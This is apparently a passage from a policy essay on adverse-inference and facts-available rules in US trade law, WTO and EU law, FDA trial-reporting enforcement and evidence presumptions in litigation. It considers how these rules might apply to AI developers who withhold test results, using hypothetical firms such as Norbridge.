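In a 2009 decision on magnesium metal from Russia, Commerce could have set the total adverse rate at 21.71%, the highest overall margin it had calculated for a respondent. It instead chose 43.58%, the highest margin it had calculated on a single transaction. According to Updegraff, Commerce said the lower rate did not give enough incentive to cooperate in future reviews. On imports worth $1 million, the choice raised the duty from $217,100 to $435,800.

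Commerce did not have to believe that 43.58% was more likely to be accurate than 21.71%. If firms that don't answer get a rate of 21.71%, a firm with a true margin of 30% does better by not answering, and a firm at 21% gains almost nothing by completing the questionnaires. The higher rate gives both a reason to answer, so it served as a penalty default. Commerce still had to find the rate in the evidence, and 43.58% was a fact in the sense that it came from a real transaction.

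The available evidence can support a duty high enough to frighten producers. In 2017 Commerce set a total adverse margin of 756.93% for two Russian producers of steel wire rod. An importer would owe about $757 in duty on $100 of rod, so few would buy any. At this level, estimating a missing fact has nearly the same practical effect as refusing access to the market.

In subsidy cases, Commerce first looks for the highest rate it has given another company under the same or a similar programme in the same proceeding, then in other proceedings about the same country. If it finds none, it takes the highest rate for any programme in that country that the industry could have used. Commerce has decades of such rates, whereas Norbridge's regulator had scores for only three comparable models.

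### Corroboration

Commerce classifies information from the petition, the original investigation or an earlier review as secondary information because it did not come from the current inquiry. The statute requires Commerce to corroborate such information "to the extent practicable" from independent sources, such as price lists, import statistics and customs data.

Corroboration means checking that the information has some value as evidence, not that it is correct. Cannon and Caryl's *Salvaging Court, Agency and Private Litigant Resources When Faced with Non-Cooperative Parties* quotes an official commentary on the 1994 law that explains why. Commerce could prove that the chosen facts were the best substitute only by comparing them with the missing information, which it does not have. If corroboration is impracticable, Commerce may still draw the adverse inference.

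An older argument treats the firm's silence as evidence of its margin. In *Rhone Poulenc* (1990), the Federal Circuit allowed Commerce to infer that the highest earlier margin was the best evidence of the current one, because a company that knew the rule and had a lower margin would have produced the figures to prove it. This is the unravelling argument, and its theoretical weaknesses also apply in court.

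### Accuracy against punishment

How far an adverse rate may depart from a firm's actual rate has been in dispute for decades. In *De Cecco* (2000), a case about an Italian pasta maker, the Federal Circuit said the rate should be a reasonably accurate estimate of the firm's actual rate, "albeit with some built-in increase intended as a deterrent to non-compliance". Commerce could use the rate to discourage firms from withholding information, but could not punish a firm with a rate that its own investigation had discredited.

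Courts enforced this more strictly over the next 15 years. In *Gallant Ocean* (2010), the Federal Circuit required a rate to reflect the "commercial reality" of the silent firm, which tended to mean comparing that firm with similar ones that had cooperated. Cannon and Caryl, who represent American producers, complain about the results. In one case, Commerce started with rates of 383.60% and 227.73%, and the court accepted a rate only after three more rounds had brought it down to 145.90%. In another, the court rejected a rate of 216.01% and later one of 130.81%.

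*De Cecco* had treated an adverse rate as an estimate of the firm's rate plus an increase for not cooperating. In 2015, Congress sided with Commerce and amended the law in the Trade Preferences Extension Act. Commerce can now apply the highest available rate without estimating what the firm's rate would have been if it had cooperated. It also no longer has to show that the rate reflects the firm's commercial reality, or to corroborate a margin that it applied earlier in the same proceeding.

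Commerce still has to establish the failure to cooperate, choose a rate from the sources the statute allows, and, before applying the highest rate, evaluate the situation that led to the adverse inference. Courts have interpreted this last duty modestly, as the end of the Hung Vuong case suggests. In 2020 Baker had upheld most of Commerce's findings but sent two back. In one, Commerce had blamed Hung Vuong for its customers' failure to answer questions, without first telling the company that this was a problem. In the other, Commerce had dismissed the company's production data as mathematically impossible, because the fillets and by-products weighed millions of kilograms more than the fish they came from. It had not addressed Hung Vuong's explanation that the by-products picked up water on the factory floor.

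Commerce dropped both points and reached the same result on the remaining ones. Baker (2021), in *Hung Vuong Corporation v. United States*, upheld the $3.87 rate, although it came from a review of another exporter six years earlier and exceeded the $2.39 rate for Vietnamese producers without a rate of their own. Hung Vuong objected that it had handed over many documents and hosted a long inspection. Baker replied that the law does not fix how much weight Commerce must give to partial cooperation. This weakens the incentive to cooperate, because a firm that knows it has already failed on one central point may see little reason to spend more on the others.

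Updegraff noted in 2018 that courts also deferred to Commerce's reading of the statute under the *Chevron* doctrine. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges now interpret the statute themselves. They still uphold findings of fact supported by substantial evidence, and most disputes about adverse facts concern findings of fact.

### The WTO's version

Article 6.8 of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Anti-Dumping Agreement allows every member's authorities to use facts available if a party refuses access to necessary information, does not provide it within a reasonable period or significantly impedes the investigation. Annex II adds safeguards that resemble those in American law. Authorities should tell parties early what information they need and what will happen if they don't provide it. They should not disregard imperfect information from a party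 that has acted to the best of its ability. If they reject evidence, they should give reasons and allow a further explanation. They should also treat secondary sources with "special circumspection".

Annex II ends by acknowledging that a party that withholds information may get a less favourable result than if it had cooperated. The American statute expressly permits authorities to draw an adverse inference, whereas Annex II does not expressly direct them to seek a less favourable result.

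In *US–Carbon Steel (India)*, a 2014 decision under the parallel rule for subsidies, the WTO's Appellate Body held that authorities must look for facts that reasonably replace the missing information, with the aim of reaching an accurate determination. They may take a party's failure to cooperate into account, but may not select adverse facts to punish that party. India's challenge to the American statute as written nevertheless failed. The statute allows but does not require Commerce to draw adverse inferences, so Commerce can apply it in a way that complies with WTO rules.

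The magnesium decision is hard to reconcile with this standard if Commerce preferred 43.58% only because of the incentive. Commerce would need to explain why that figure was a reasonable replacement for the missing one. Months after the Appellate Body emphasised accuracy, the 2015 amendment moved American law further from the WTO approach by no longer requiring Commerce to estimate the true rate.

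### Article 16 of the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation

The European Commission has a similar power outside traditional trade cases. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation of 2022 lets it investigate companies that operate in the EU with financial help from non-EU governments. Under Article 16, the Commission may base its decision on the facts available if a company or the government concerned gives incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, misses a deadline, refuses an inspection or otherwise obstructs the investigation. The result may be less favourable to the company than if it had cooperated.

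Article 16 explicitly requires the Commission to disregard false answers. It also allows the Commission to presume that a government's contribution benefited a company if the company doesn't supply the information needed to tell. The Commission then doesn't need to find other evidence of the benefit.

Article 16 has no separate test of whether the company acted to the best of its ability, and no list of earlier rates to choose from. The Commission also needs the threat less than Commerce does, because it can inspect premises and impose fines. Article 16 is perhaps the closer model for AI regulation, because the Commission also supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, and the regulation applies the facts-available rule to investigations of individual companies rather than to the calculation of a tariff. But Article 16 still deals with money, and it gives no guidance on what the available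 facts would be for a dangerous capability that only the developer has tested.

### The case for the rule

Supporters of adverse facts argue that firms would otherwise gain by withholding unfavorable data. Updegraff gives the example of an exporter that made some home-market sales at unusually high prices, which would raise its margin. If Commerce replaced missing sales with the average of the reported ones, the exporter could lower its margin by leaving those sales out. The Federal Circuit reasoned similarly in *Mukand* (2014) that, without the threat of adverse facts, firms could wait for the preliminary rate and submit their data only if their real rate was lower.

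Cannon and Caryl add that a company's silence burdens everyone else. Commerce sends repeated requests, American producers read through long responses that omit the crucial data, and courts then hear the company argue that its rate is too high, when only the company could have shown what the rate should be. They compare this to appealing an agency's decision without first raising the objection before the agency, which American law generally does not allow. Their argument is strongest against companies that refuse outright to answer, and weaker against one like Hung Vuong, which answered at length but fell short on particular records.

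They also dispute that rates above 100% must be unrealistic, since Commerce has calculated such rates from companies' own data. One of their examples is Bestpak, a Chinese ribbon exporter that cooperated but that Commerce did not examine individually. Commerce gave it 123.83%, the average of a negligible rate for one firm and an adverse rate of 247.65% for another. Bestpak persuaded the Federal Circuit to overturn this rate. Commerce then offered to review Bestpak's own data individually, but Bestpak withdrew and accepted the 123.83%. Updegraff notes that supporters can point to Bestpak as a firm gaming the system.

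### The case against it

Bestpak's withdrawal may also have had a more innocent explanation. Grobest, a Vietnamese shrimp exporter, had received negligible margins in two successive reviews, both based on its own data. In the next review, Commerce declined to examine it individually and gave it an average rate of about 4%. Grobest sued for an individual examination and won. Commerce began that examination more than two years after the original result. By then, Grobest had changed owners and no longer wanted to bear the cost, but Commerce refused to let it withdraw. Grobest did not answer a follow-up questionnaire, and Commerce assigned it a rate of 25.76%.

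The trade court upheld this because Grobest had consciously decided not to pay the cost of cooperating. But Grobest's record gives little reason to think that its true margin was near 25.76%. The case illustrates Verrecchia's argument that firms with good news may stay silent if disclosure costs too much.

Those costs can be high. Exporters typically have 21 days to answer the first part of the questionnaire and 37 days for the rest, and Commerce seldom extends a deadline by more than 14 days. The American producers that file the petition, by contrast, can spend months preparing it. Many exporters have to translate their records and reorganise their accounts into categories they have never used. Small firms are the most likely to make mistakes and the least able to pay lawyers to correct them.

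Critics also distrust Commerce to decide whether a mistake amounts to a failure to cooperate, because it investigates and judges the same cases and has a general responsibility to promote American business. Before officials inspected Hung Vuong, a group of senators wrote asking them to do so "rigorously". The law required Commerce to put its contacts with members of Congress on the record, but it did so only after the company had found out about them. Baker called this inexcusable, but he found no evidence that it had affected the decision.

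In a 2017 case about Chinese plywood, Commerce applied total adverse facts to one producer at the preliminary stage, which excluded it from the rest of the investigation. Two months later, Commerce took up allegations of additional subsidies. Without asking the producer about them, Commerce found as an adverse fact that the producer had benefited from all of them. The final rate was 194.90%. The rule no longer gave the producer any reason to disclose, because Commerce had stopped asking it for information.

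Adverse findings can also harm companies that did everything Commerce asked. Importers often pay the resulting duty. Supporters defend this by arguing that importers will then press their suppliers to cooperate or stop buying from them. In subsidy cases, an exporter may suffer because its government did not answer Commerce's questions, since the government may be the only one that knows how a programme works. Governments therefore have a stake in these disputes, and Kazakhstan's trade ministry was among the appellants in the Federal Circuit's *Tau-Ken Temir LLP v. United States* (2025).

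An adverse finding can also affect companies that did not withhold information. In a 2017 decision on Korean steel pipe, Commerce used an adverse subsidy finding against a steel supplier to raise the estimated costs of two pipe makers that bought from it. Both pipe makers had cooperated. They received margins of 29.76% and 2.76%, and Commerce gave the average, 16.26%, to other pipe makers that it had not examined. Those companies could not have avoided the increase by disclosing more, because the missing information belonged to a supplier of their competitors.

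An AI regulator could cause similar harm if it used an adverse finding about one developer's model as evidence about another's. Many firms build products on models they did not train and cannot fully inspect. If the regulator assumed the worst about such a model because its developer would not answer, those firms would bear some of the consequences without having the information that could correct the assumption. The threat might still push the developer to answer if those firms could switch to another supplier and the developer cared about losing their business.

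## Whether the threat of an adverse result makes firms cooperate

Commerce uses adverse rates to make silence cost more than an honest answer. But comparing the two duties leaves out the cost of answering. A firm that cares only about money cooperates when:

*expected loss from cooperating + cost of answering < loss under the default*

Suppose an exporter makes a profit of $2 million a year on US sales of $10 million. It expects an honest answer to produce a margin of 10%, which would cost it $1 million if it paid the duty itself. Lawyers, accountants and translators would charge $600,000 to complete the questionnaire. The adverse rate is 40%, or $4 million, but the exporter would stop selling to the United States rather than pay that much, so the most it can lose by refusing is its $2 million profit.

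| Exporter's situation | Expected loss if it cooperates | Loss if it refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects a margin of 10% | $1.0m + $0.6m = $1.6m | $2.0m | Cooperate |
| Expects a margin of 15% | $1.5m + $0.6m = $2.1m | $2.0m | Refuse |
| Expects 10%, but answering costs $1.1m | $1.0m + $1.1m = $2.1m | $2.0m | Refuse |
| Expects 10%, but Commerce is as likely as not to reject its answers and apply the adverse rate | (0.5 × $1.0m) + (0.5 × $2.0m) + $0.6m = $2.1m | $2.0m | Refuse |

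The exporters in the last two rows have the same margin as the one in the first, so their silence does not mean they have worse results to hide. Raising the adverse rate from 40% to 400% would not change any of the four decisions, because the exporters would leave the market at either rate.

Moore (2005), in *"Facts Available" Dumping Allegations*, modelled this choice with game theory. Refusing can be a firm's best option if answering is expensive enough, and answering costs more when the authority gives more weight to the domestic producers that brought the case. Firms also consider their chances of winning, since the International Trade Commission may find that the imports injured nobody, in which case the firm pays no lasting duty whether it cooperated or not. This possibility lowers the duty a firm expects to pay whether it cooperates or refuses, but a firm that cooperates still has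 to pay for its answers, so refusing becomes more attractive.

### What exporters did

In US dumping investigations from 1995 to 2002, 37% of foreign firms received facts-available margins. Duties averaged 31% for firms that cooperated and 87% for those that did not. Individual firms' decisions fit a model in which some rationally choose not to cooperate, so bias against imports at the Commerce Department is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

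Moore (2004), in *Can the US Dump Antidumping?*, counted facts-available margins in 224 of 501 decisions over the same years, or 45%. The two counts may cover different sets of firms. On either count, a large minority of firms received the result that the threat was supposed to make them avoid.

Japanese firms were among the most likely not to cooperate. Between 1990 and 1994, Commerce used facts available for 22 of the 32 Japanese firms in Moore's data, and their dumping margins averaged 68%. The other ten firms' margins averaged 31%. Moore suggests that a 31% duty may already have been enough to shut a firm out of the American market, so firms gained little by cooperating to avoid a 68% duty. From 1995 to 2002, Commerce used facts available for 52 of 61 Japanese firms, even though Japanese companies had long experience of these investigations.

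Firms that have been through one case might cooperate more in the next, or they might stop trying. Moore's data don't show that they stop trying. Firms with earlier experience were more likely to receive facts-available margins, but the difference disappeared when he accounted for the firms' industries and countries.

The reviews held five years after Commerce imposes a duty give better evidence that firms weigh the cost of cooperating against their prospects. If American producers want to keep the duty, Commerce decides whether dumping would be likely to continue without it, and the Commission decides whether the injury would. If the foreign firms don't respond to Commerce, it in effect assumes that dumping will continue. Moore examined 231 such reviews between 1998 and 2002. Foreign firms stayed out of Commerce's part in 207 of them, and Commerce ended none of the duties, while the Commission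 ended 59.

For the 32 duties dating from after the start of 1995, foreign firms stayed out of Commerce's part of the reviews 30 times but out of the Commission's part only eight times. The product and the duty were the same in both parts, so neither explains the difference. Firms mostly ignored the agency that never decided in their favour and paid lawyers to argue before the one that sometimes did. However, they may not have calculated their chances very precisely. Only two of the 24 full Commission reviews of these duties ended in success for the firms, and Moore was somewhat surprised that Chinese and Japanese firms kept trying against such poor odds.

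### Why the gap between 31% and 87% is not the effect of refusing

The two averages differ by 56 percentage points, but refusing to cooperate did not necessarily raise a firm's duty by that much. The effect of refusing is the difference between what a firm paid and what it would have paid if it had cooperated. If the firms that refused would have averaged 60% because they really were dumping heavily, refusing added 27 points, and if they would have averaged 20%, it added 67. Nobody knows what they would have paid, because they never supplied the data.

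The two groups could also differ in other ways, since some industries and countries receive high margins even when firms cooperate. *Evolving discretionary practices of U.S. antidumping activity* (Blonigen, 2006) controlled for the exporter's country, changes in the law and the other methods Commerce used. Across 1,590 margins from cases filed between 1980 and 2000, adverse facts were still associated with margins about 63 points higher. These controls make the comparison fairer, but they cannot correct for firms that refused to cooperate because they knew their own figures were bad.

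A legislator wants to know how many more firms cooperate because refusing is costly. Even a perfect estimate of how much refusing costs a firm would not show this. Every exporter in the data faced some threat of adverse facts. Without a comparable group that faced no threat, or a much weaker one, we cannot tell how many of the 63% who avoided a facts-available margin would have cooperated without the threat.

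### Refusal or an impossible questionnaire?

By Blonigen's yearly figures, Commerce used facts available in an average of 10.6% of cases in 1980–84, 39.6% in 1991–95 and about 36% in 1996–2000. The use of adverse facts rose faster, from about 3% in the first period to about 34% in the last. Blonigen also found that these methods came to add more to a firm's margin when Commerce applied them. The comparison over time is rough, but if a harsher threat were enough to make firms cooperate, the share of firms with adverse margins should have fallen.

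One explanation is that Commerce became harder to satisfy. In a 1979–80 case on microwave ovens, Toshiba did not supply all the information needed to compare its domestic and export models. Commerce used Toshiba's own product literature instead and was willing to consider further information that it could verify before its final decision. When another Japanese company, Mitutoyo, left one section of the questionnaire unanswered in a 1987–88 case, Commerce applied the highest margin in the American producers' petition to the sales concerned.

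Around the same time, Commerce introduced a policy of giving cooperative firms a lower facts-available rate than uncooperative ones. This should have rewarded firms for trying to cooperate, but Blonigen observed that Commerce often classed firms as uncooperative for seemingly minor omissions. He noted that using facts available more often also reduced its staff's workload.

The WTO rules that took effect in 1995 protect firms that do their best but submit imperfect data, which should have made cooperation safer, but Moore found little improvement. Commerce used facts available in 43% of decisions in the five years before the change and 45% in the eight years after it. The share of facts-available cases in which it replaced only part of a firm's data rose from 17% to 27%. But the average margin in those partial cases also rose, from 30% to 50%, so firms that supplied some usable data gained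 less than they might have expected from the rules. Moore (2006) again concluded in a later article, *U.S. facts-available antidumping decisions*, that the reform had not fundamentally improved how Commerce applied the rule.

Under the inequality, a firm's refusal can be both rational and a response to an unreasonable authority. If Commerce demands more data, answering costs more, and if it rejects more answers, even a diligent firm is less likely to escape the adverse rate. Evidence that firms refuse deliberately therefore does not show that the authority's demands were fair.

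The statistics also group together firms that did not try to cooperate and firms that tried and failed. The shrimp exporter Grobest, whose appeal the Federal Circuit rejected in *Viet I-Mei Frozen Foods Co. v. US*, had stopped cooperating, while Hung Vuong had answered at length. A dataset that records only whether Commerce applied adverse facts would put both firms in the same category.

Commerce's growing strictness seems to explain the increase during the 1980s better than firms' choices do. Blonigen documents the change in Commerce's practice, and firms had no obvious reason to become several times more willing to risk a growing penalty. Firms' calculations better explain why they ignored Commerce's five-year reviews while contesting the Commission's. Neither finding supports raising the adverse rate without first checking whether a firm that makes a serious effort can satisfy the authority.

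### A penalty that the FDA has hardly used

Clinical trials in the United States provide a contrast, because the regulator has been able to impose a large penalty but has rarely threatened a specific company or researcher with it. Under a 2007 law, companies and researchers that test drugs and medical devices must generally post their results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's primary completion date. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), the results include harmful events, and the duty does not cover the earliest drug trials or small feasibility studies of devices.

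If a trial's sponsor does not correct a violation within 30 days of a formal notice, the FDA can seek a fine of up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a full year. The government can also withhold grants and, in serious cases, seek an injunction or a criminal conviction.

The detailed regulations took effect in January 2017, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The earliest formal notice listed on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page is dated April 2021. By July 2026 the list had eight names and no fines.

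An internal FDA analysis found no results posted for 29.6% of trials that were past their deadline and very likely required to report, according to RTTNews' *FDA Reminds 2200 Sponsors And Researchers To Disclose Trial Results* (2026). The other 70% or so includes trials that reported late, so the share that met the deadline was probably lower.

Even 70% is surprisingly high if the inequality counts only the fine. A sponsor was very unlikely to receive a formal notice, and one that did could still avoid the fine by posting the results within 30 days. Waiting therefore carried almost no risk of a fine, whereas preparing the results took work. Most sponsors must have had other reasons to report, such as concern for their reputation, a wish to keep research grants or a habit of obeying the law.

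Some sponsors also wanted the FDA to approve a drug. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind approved drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Only 10 of the 101 trials from before the 2007 law had results on the register, compared with all 41 trials that the law covered. For 32 of those 41, the results appeared within 30 days of the drug's approval. These sponsors had a successful product and continuing business with the regulator, so their perfect record is weak evidence of whether companies report results after abandoning a drug because of a disappointing trial.

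The same research found that disappointing results were the most likely to be missing from the medical literature. Before the law, researchers published all 72 trials with positive results, none with a misleading interpretation. Of the 29 trials without positive results, ten remained unpublished and seven appeared with misleading interpretations. Under the law, only six trials lacked positive results. Researchers published all six, one with a misleading interpretation. This is encouraging, but six trials are too few to establish how much difference the law made.

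A comparison with trials that the reporting duty doesn't cover also suggests that the duty makes some difference. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, about 90% of the overdue trials run by 30 leading British universities had no results on the American register. American law required results for only four of the 1,468 trials with missing results. But British universities differ from American drug companies in more than their legal duties, so we cannot attribute the whole difference in reporting to the law.

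### What happened after the FDA named sponsors

The FDA's list includes a response letter for six of the eight sponsors, dated between about three and a half and ten months after the notice. When the FDA had issued only five notices, UAEM, a group that campaigns for the publication of trial results, wrote that they were highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. It also pointed out that the FDA had never fined a sponsor.

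Formal notices plausibly work because they turn a remote possibility of punishment into a deadline with a daily fine for missing it, and a sponsor that has finished its trial can usually meet the deadline. Publicity may help too. But the FDA chose which sponsors to pursue, and there is no similar group without notices to compare them with. The list also leaves out sponsors that complied after the preliminary letter the FDA sends first. UAEM petitioned the agency to publish those letters too, arguing, according to FDA (2024), that publication might make enforcement more effective. Publication would also let outsiders count how many sponsors comply before they receive a formal notice.

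On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers connected with over 3,000 trials. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* describes the reminders, which were not formal notices, as an extra chance to comply before the agency considered further action. A later count of the same trials would show how many sponsors reported after a general reminder, though some would have done so anyway. In October the FDA sent formal notices to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

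### A few very large AI developers

Trade researchers can calculate averages from hundreds of decisions, but an AI regulator might send the same demand to only six developers. If five answered, the response rate would be 83%, and one more refusal would reduce it to 67%. With so few firms, researchers could not statistically separate the effect of a threat from the circumstances of the developer that refused.

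A high average reporting rate would also be less useful to this regulator than to doctors. When 70% of trials report their results, doctors learn something about many treatments. If five of six developers disclose their pathogen tests, the regulator still knows nothing about the sixth developer's model, which may be the most dangerous.

The inequality applies to AI more readily than the percentages do. Unlike a small exporter, a very large developer can usually afford the staff to answer, so its main reason not to answer would be what the answer might reveal, such as a trade secret or a result that would delay a launch. If it refuses to hand over a test result it has, the regulator has better grounds for suspicion than Commerce had with many exporters, especially if the regulator can keep trade secrets confidential.

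A large developer may also lose more than an exporter by leaving a market, which would make a threat to exclude its model more powerful. But the developer may doubt that the regulator will carry out the threat if thousands of local businesses already depend on its products. The FDA's experience suggests that a large maximum fine does little to make sponsors submit missing reports if they don't expect to pay it. For a wealthy developer, a fine of $10,000 a day would hardly matter even if it were certain to pay.

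Moore's comparison of Commerce with the Commission suggests a better way to learn from a small number of firms. Researchers could compare one developer's answers to two regulators that ask similar questions, where only one regulator can draw adverse inferences. They could also compare the developer's answers before and after a regulator first used that power. They would have to read the correspondence closely, because a fuller answer might be due to a change in the questions or the model rather than to the threat.

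Such research would also need a reliable way to tell whether a firm has cooperated. In the trade data, a firm counts as cooperative only if Commerce accepts its answers. An AI regulator that cannot check developers' replies might receive more of them after making a threat and conclude that the threat had worked, even if some of the additional replies were false.

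## Court presumptions against a party that withholds evidence

When an exporter withholds its figures, the Commerce Department finds substitutes and sets the duty itself. A civil court has a narrower job, often just deciding whether one party owes the other money, and it relies on the parties for most of the evidence. It therefore seldom needs to replace missing evidence. It can instead assume that the evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it, or treat the disputed point as proved.

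The best-known American rule of this kind covers electronic evidence that a party has lost or destroyed, while the EU's new rule on defective products applies when a company still has the evidence and won't hand it over.

### Lost evidence in American courts

Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A company that sees a lawsuit coming must therefore keep the records that bear on it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form in December 2015, governs what a federal court may do if electronic records disappear. On the text in *Amended Rule 37(e)*, the court has to ask:

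1. Should the party have preserved the information because it was in a lawsuit or could anticipate one?
2. Did it lose the information by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it?
3. Is the information impossible to restore or replace through more discovery?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the court presume that the information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

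Jurors can decline to make the presumption if the judge says they "may" make it, but not if the judge says they "must". In both cases they presume only that the lost information was unfavourable, and they still have to weigh that against the other evidence.

Before 2015, several federal appeals courts held that negligence could justify an adverse inference, as *Rule 37(e)* (2015) recounts. The committee that drafted the 2015 amendment expressly rejected that approach in a note that Logikcull quotes. It reasoned that a party that destroys evidence to keep it out of a trial probably expected the evidence to hurt its case, while a careless party may just as easily lose records that would have helped it.

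To illustrate this reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that half of the developers facing such lawsuits have damaging test logs. Accidents destroy 10% of logs, whatever they contain. Another 30% of the developers with damaging logs delete them on purpose, as do 2% of those with harmless logs.

- If the court knows that the loss was an accident, the chance that the logs were damaging is still 50%.
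- If it knows that the deletion was deliberate, the chance is 30 ÷ (30 + 2), or 94%.
- If it cannot tell, the chance is 40 ÷ (40 + 12), or 77%.

The committee was right about known accidents. But a court that cannot tell why the logs are gone is not allowed to instruct the jury to presume they were damaging, even though the odds in this example are more than three to one that they were. The court can partly make up for this by letting both sides give the jury evidence about the loss. Intent is hard to prove. FBT Gibbons' *Unintentional Consequences?* describes a Maryland case involving the drug company Actelion in which the court found insufficient evidence of intent.

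The rule also depends on when the evidence was lost. A developer that routinely deletes its test logs after 30 days, before anybody is hurt or threatens to sue, usually hasn't violated any duty enforced by Rule 37(e). Commerce was stricter with the fish producer Hung Vuong, which lost its case partly because it should have known to keep its records for the next review.

### From a plausible claim to a presumed defect

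The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for injuries their defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must ordinarily prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Articles 9 and 10 help claimants who lack the manufacturer's evidence.

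Suppose Norbridge releases a health assistant in Germany in January 2027. A user, Weber, asks it about her chest pain. It tells her that she probably strained a muscle and that she can wait until Monday to see a doctor. She is having a heart attack, and the delay damages her heart. One bad answer does not prove that the assistant is defective, because any health assistant will sometimes be wrong. Norbridge's test logs would show how often the assistant missed heart attacks before release. Weber asks for the logs and Norbridge refuses, so she sues.

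Weber first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her copy of the conversation and her hospital records will probably suffice. She does not yet have to show that the assistant was more likely than not defective.

The court then orders Norbridge to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. Weber might get the logs on heart symptoms, though not every test of the model. The court can also require Norbridge to present the logs in a form she can understand.

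If Norbridge disobeys the order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the assistant is defective. Weber still has to prove her injury and its cause, but under Article 10 the court also presumes the causal link if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. Harm from late treatment seems to be of that kind when an assistant misses heart attacks.

Norbridge can try to disprove either presumption. It might produce an independent study showing that the assistant recognises heart attacks reliably, or medical evidence that the damage occurred before Weber asked her question. The logs may be its best evidence on the defect, so a developer with favourable logs has a strong reason to disclose them.

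At a hearing in April 2026, the law professor Gerhard Wagner predicted that the threat of a court order would encourage developers to show their evidence even before a lawsuit, which would deter hopeless claims, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). The German consumer federation wanted an enforceable right to information before a lawsuit, but Wagner saw little need for one.

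His prediction concerns companies with good evidence, and a company with bad evidence may prefer the presumption. Suppose Weber's claim is worth €50,000 and 400 other users have similar claims but don't know it. If the logs became public and all 400 sued successfully, Norbridge would owe them another €20 million. If it refuses to disclose the logs, it may lose only Weber's €50,000. The other users could seek disclosure orders and presumptions of their own, so refusing is cheap only if few of them sue. Weber gets her compensation either way, but if Norbridge refuses, nobody outside the company learns how often the assistant misses heart attacks.

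### Logs that no longer exist, and logs that settle nothing

Article 9 of the directive covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that deleted its logs or never tested has nothing to hand over. The directive has no counterpart to Rule 37(e), which covers lost evidence, though national courts may have their own rules for it.

| Norbridge's conduct | American federal court | Court applying the EU directive |
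|---|---|---|
| Keeps the logs and defies an order to produce them | May treat the disputed facts as established, under a separate part of Rule 37 | Presumes a defect unless Norbridge disproves it |
| Carelessly loses the logs after Weber threatens to sue | May repair the harm to her case, but may not presume that the logs were unfavourable | Has no specific presumption for lost evidence; national law may provide one |
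| Deletes the logs to keep them from her | May presume that they were unfavourable, or decide the case against Norbridge | Has the same gap, although national law may treat deliberate destruction more harshly |
| Never ran the test | Cannot use Rule 37(e), because nothing was lost | Presumes a defect if the omission means that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm |

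As with other disclosure duties, Eastmoor gains from never having run its test unless the law required one.

Weber can also seek a presumption without showing misconduct. If she still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows they are likely. A developer like Calloway, which disclosed everything but could not show what its tests meant, could therefore still face a presumption.

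### What the directive covers, and where it applies

The directive's definition of a product includes software. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that this covers software supplied through the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive excludes free and open-source software that is not developed or supplied commercially. It appears to cover some models that a company uses only internally, because "manufacturer" includes a firm that develops a product for its own use, and the rules apply to products first used commercially in the EU.

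But only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and damage to data they don't use for work. Someone unfairly rejected for a job by an AI system would usually have no claim under the directive. A regulator also can't use Article 9 to demand pathogen tests before anyone is hurt.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that enter the market or first come into use from that date. At least four have done so. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In November, Eversheds Sutherland's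 *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as having finished, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of the Lithuanian act.

Other countries will probably miss the deadline. As of 4 December, Ireland had not published a draft (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026), and Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Until national law implements a directive, a person generally cannot rely on it against a private company. Judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not be enough to create a new presumption.

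The national versions also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order defendants to produce new documents that organise existing information, whereas Finland's limits orders to existing evidence and rules out fines for refusal. This could decide whether Weber gets a readable summary or a mass of raw logs. Finland and Sweden also propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties". Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this, since it generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules.

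### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, in which the claimant must show that somebody behaved wrongly. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022) describes it as a set of common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. The directive could have helped people with claims outside product liability, such as the rejected job applicant.

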